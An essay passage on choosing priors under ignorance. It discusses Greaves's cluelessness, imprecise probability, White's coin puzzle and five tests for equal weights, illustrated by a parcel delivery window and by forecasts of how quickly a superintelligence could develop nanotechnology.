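In *Cluelessness* (2016), a paper on the remote consequences of our actions, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends some uses of equal weights without appealing to caution. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive. This might determine whether a murderous dictator exists in the 22nd century. Such effects almost certainly matter more in the end than the help itself.

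But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an exactly matching story in which not helping does. Greaves argues that we should consider the two equally likely, so these remote effects cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping and not helping. She calls this simple cluelessness.

Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference leads to contradictions, and that nobody yet knows how to restrict it correctly. She argues that these contradictions do not discredit every use of equal weights, because almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. She adds that medical statistics usually starts from an even prior, and that someone who rejected all such priors would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about test results. This last claim is too strong, because doctors can often base the prior on how common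 a disease is.

In complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reasons to expect one action to have better remote consequences, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments do not mirror one another. Greaves thinks it clear that inconclusive arguments for and against a claim do not oblige anyone to give it a probability of 1/2.

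*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, equal weights lose some of their most convincing uses, but they are no easier to justify where reasons conflict.

The nanotechnology question is mostly a case of complex cluelessness. The reasons to expect a fast result include the speed of a superintelligence's thinking, its ability to run many experiments at once and the success of AlphaFold 2 with proteins. The reasons to expect a slow one include waiting for equipment, experiments that depend on earlier results and the long struggle to place a few carbon atoms. Swapping "within a week" and "more than a year" does not turn any of the reasons for one into a reason for the other.

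Equal weights could be acceptable for some smaller questions about the same project. For example, if a superintelligence divided its candidate designs at random between two identical laboratories, each laboratory would be equally likely to receive the working design.

Greaves doubts that complex cluelessness is always a serious problem. People face such conflicting reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most decide without feeling paralysed. A forecaster can likewise weigh the reasons about nanotechnology and settle on a probability, but that probability will rest on a judgement about the reasons, not on indifference between them.

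### Holding a set of priors

A forecaster who cannot weigh the reasons may prefer to hold a set of priors, as Benétreau-Dupin recommends for cases of ignorance. In this approach, called imprecise probability, the forecaster updates each prior separately and reports the range of answers.

Suppose the set contains log-uniform priors for nanotechnology with every lower limit from one minute to 30 days and every upper limit from 30 to 300 years. The medians then range from 2.8 days to five years. Reporting this range is more candid than answering "three days", although readers could easily mistake it for the range of times in which the work will probably be finished.

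Decisions are harder with a set of priors than with a single prior. Suppose it costs $1 million to prepare for nanotechnology arriving within a week of superintelligence, and preparing would prevent a $10 million loss if it did. With a single prior, preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. The uniform, log-uniform and speed-based distributions give 0.06%, 56% and 99.99%, so preparing is worthwhile under the last two but not under the first.

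Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an action unless some other action is better on every prior, so it permits both preparing and not preparing. A restrictive rule forbids an action if another is better on any prior, so it forbids both. The third rule leaves it indeterminate which action is permissible. Greaves thinks this rule comes closest to explaining the discomfort people feel, but it doesn't help them choose.

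Benétreau-Dupin lists further decision rules. One is to choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest, which here means preparing. Another is to choose the action whose highest expected value is highest, which here means not preparing. A forecaster who avoids choosing a prior may therefore have to choose a decision rule instead, and that choice may matter just as much.

The main cost of imprecise probability is that new evidence may fail to narrow the set. For a process with no known upper limit, Benétreau-Dupin uses priors whose density is proportional to T^(−γ), with a different prior for every γ above 1. Suppose the work takes at least one minute and is still unfinished after a time t. Then each prior gives

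P(T > M | T > t) = (t/M)^(γ−1), and therefore

median = t × 2^(1/(γ−1)).

| γ | Median after 1 day without success | After 30 days | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 days | 42 days | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 2 days | 60 days | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 4 days | 120 days | 4 years |
| 1.1 | 2.8 years | 84 years | 1,024 years |

The medians are counted from the start of the work. In every column, the largest median is about 724 times the smallest, so waiting longer does not bring the priors closer together. If the set includes every γ above 1, it has no latest median, because the median grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

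Some of these priors predicted the failures much better than others. The prior with γ = 1.1 gave a 34% chance of no success in the first 30 days, while the prior with γ = 3 gave less than one in a billion. A forecaster who had combined them into a single prior would now rely almost entirely on the first. A forecaster who holds them as a set updates each one separately and keeps both. They could discard priors that predicted badly, but they would need to set a threshold for doing so.

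White raised a different objection in the same 2010 paper in which he defended the principle of indifference. Suppose a friend knows whether a superintelligence would need less than a week, and a forecaster does not. The friend covers both sides of a fair coin, then writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The forecaster knows the true answer is on heads, but cannot tell which side is heads. They toss the coin, and it lands with "less than a week" facing up.

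Before the toss, the forecaster's credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin has landed heads only if "less than a week" is true, so the two must have the same credence. If a prior gives "less than a week" a probability of c, Bayes's theorem gives

P(heads | "less than a week" faces up) = (c/2) / (c/2 + (1 − c)/2) = c.

If c ranges from 0.06% to 99.99% across the set, the credence in heads now has the same range. The range would have become just as wide if the coin had landed the other way up, so the forecaster could have predicted the widening before the toss. White found it absurd that looking at a fair coin should have this effect.

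Defenders of imprecise probability, such as the philosopher James Joyce, accept the result. The forecaster has learned that "heads" and "less than a week" are either both true or both false, so ignorance about one becomes ignorance about the other. That seems a fair reply, but it means that learning something can leave a person with a less definite opinion. A single prior avoids this, because the credence in heads moves from 1/2 to c. But White's puzzle doesn't help the forecaster choose c when there are several incompatible ways to apply equal weights.

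### Five tests

These arguments suggest five practical tests. Equal weights are a reasonable basis for a forecast to the extent that:

- the forecaster has a reason for the partition other than convenience;
- evidence sets the limits of the range;
- other reasonable scales give nearly the same answer;
- new data will soon outweigh the prior;
- the decision does not turn on the median.

A forecast can fail some of the tests and still be useful. If every reasonable prior leads to the same decision, it hardly matters which one the forecaster chose. A poor prior also does little harm if someone is about to collect a lot of data.

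There is a quick calculation for the third test. Let r be the upper limit divided by the lower one. The uniform median divided by the log-uniform median is

(√r + 1/√r) / 2,

and the log-uniform median exceeds the speed-based median by the same factor. The factor is 1.06 when r is 2, 1.7 when r is 10 and about 5 when r is 100. For the range from one minute to 30 years, it is almost 2,000. A forecaster who can narrow the range to a factor of two therefore has little need to worry about the scale.

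### A parcel between noon and four

A delivery company tells a customer that a parcel will arrive between noon and 4 pm. The customer knows nothing about the van's route and gives every minute the same probability, so the median arrival time is 2 pm.

The customer has a good reason for using equal intervals of time. For any route that brings the van at 12:30, a similar route in the opposite direction brings it at about 3:30, and the customer has no reason to think either route more likely. These paired routes resemble the matching stories in Greaves's simple cases.

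The limits come from the company's schedule, and small errors in them have little effect on the forecast. If one parcel in 20 arrives after 4 pm, the median arrival time moves only from 2:00 to 2:06 pm.

The choice among reasonable scales also matters little. If the van leaves the depot at 8 am, the parcel arrives between four and eight hours later. Giving equal weight to equal ratios of travel time puts the median at 1:39 pm, and giving equal weight to equal intervals of speed puts it at 1:20 pm. Measuring from noon can give a very different answer. Equal weights on equal ratios from one minute to four hours after noon put the median at about 12:15 pm. But the van's journey doesn't begin at noon, so this scale is not reasonable.

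New data soon outweighs the prior. A message that the van is three stops away is more useful than any calculation from the delivery window, and a regular customer can also keep records. Suppose one customer starts as if they had seen one early delivery and one late one, where "late" means in the later half of the window, and another starts as if they had seen four early and one late. The first gives the next delivery a 50% chance of being late, and the second gives it a 20% chance. After both see 20 deliveries, 15 of them late, their probabilities are 73% and 64%.

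Finally, the customer's decision is unlikely to depend on the exact forecast. Suppose they have to go out for an hour, a neighbour will wait in for $2, and a missed parcel means a trip to the depot that they would pay $20 to avoid. Paying the neighbour makes sense if the chance of a delivery during that hour is above 10%. Equal weights give 25%. A customer who thinks the later half of the window is twice as likely as the earlier half gets between 17% and 33%, depending on the hour, so paying makes sense for them too.

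### An invention with no precedent

A forecast of how long a superintelligence would take to build nanotechnology does much worse on the first three tests. Forecasters know too much about couriers, chemistry and laboratories to claim ignorance of the scale. Almost no evidence supports the one-minute limit, and the median can be two minutes, three days or 15 years depending on the scale.

The fourth test has a mixed result. The event can happen for the first time only once, and days without success are weak evidence about how many remain. But researchers could learn much before a superintelligence exists, for example by measuring how often molecular parts behave as simulations predict or how long one round of experiments takes. These data would help a forecaster who had broken the project into steps, but would be of little use to one who had only given equal weights to seconds, minutes and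 hours, because that forecaster would have no estimates of individual steps to correct.

The result of the fifth test depends on the decision. Suppose a government needs a year to set up safeguards and wants them in place before anyone has nanotechnology. It can start now or wait until superintelligence arrives. Waiting fails if the superintelligence needs less than a year to develop nanotechnology. The probability of that is 3% on the uniform scale, 79% on the logarithmic scale and almost 100% on the speed-based scale.

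If the cost of starting now is 1% of the harm that the safeguards would prevent, starting now is the better choice under all three forecasts, even with a 20% chance that nanotechnology never arrives. If the cost is half the harm, waiting is better under the uniform forecast and starting now is better under the other two. The government's decision would then depend on the choice of scale, and it would do better to find out how long the steps take.
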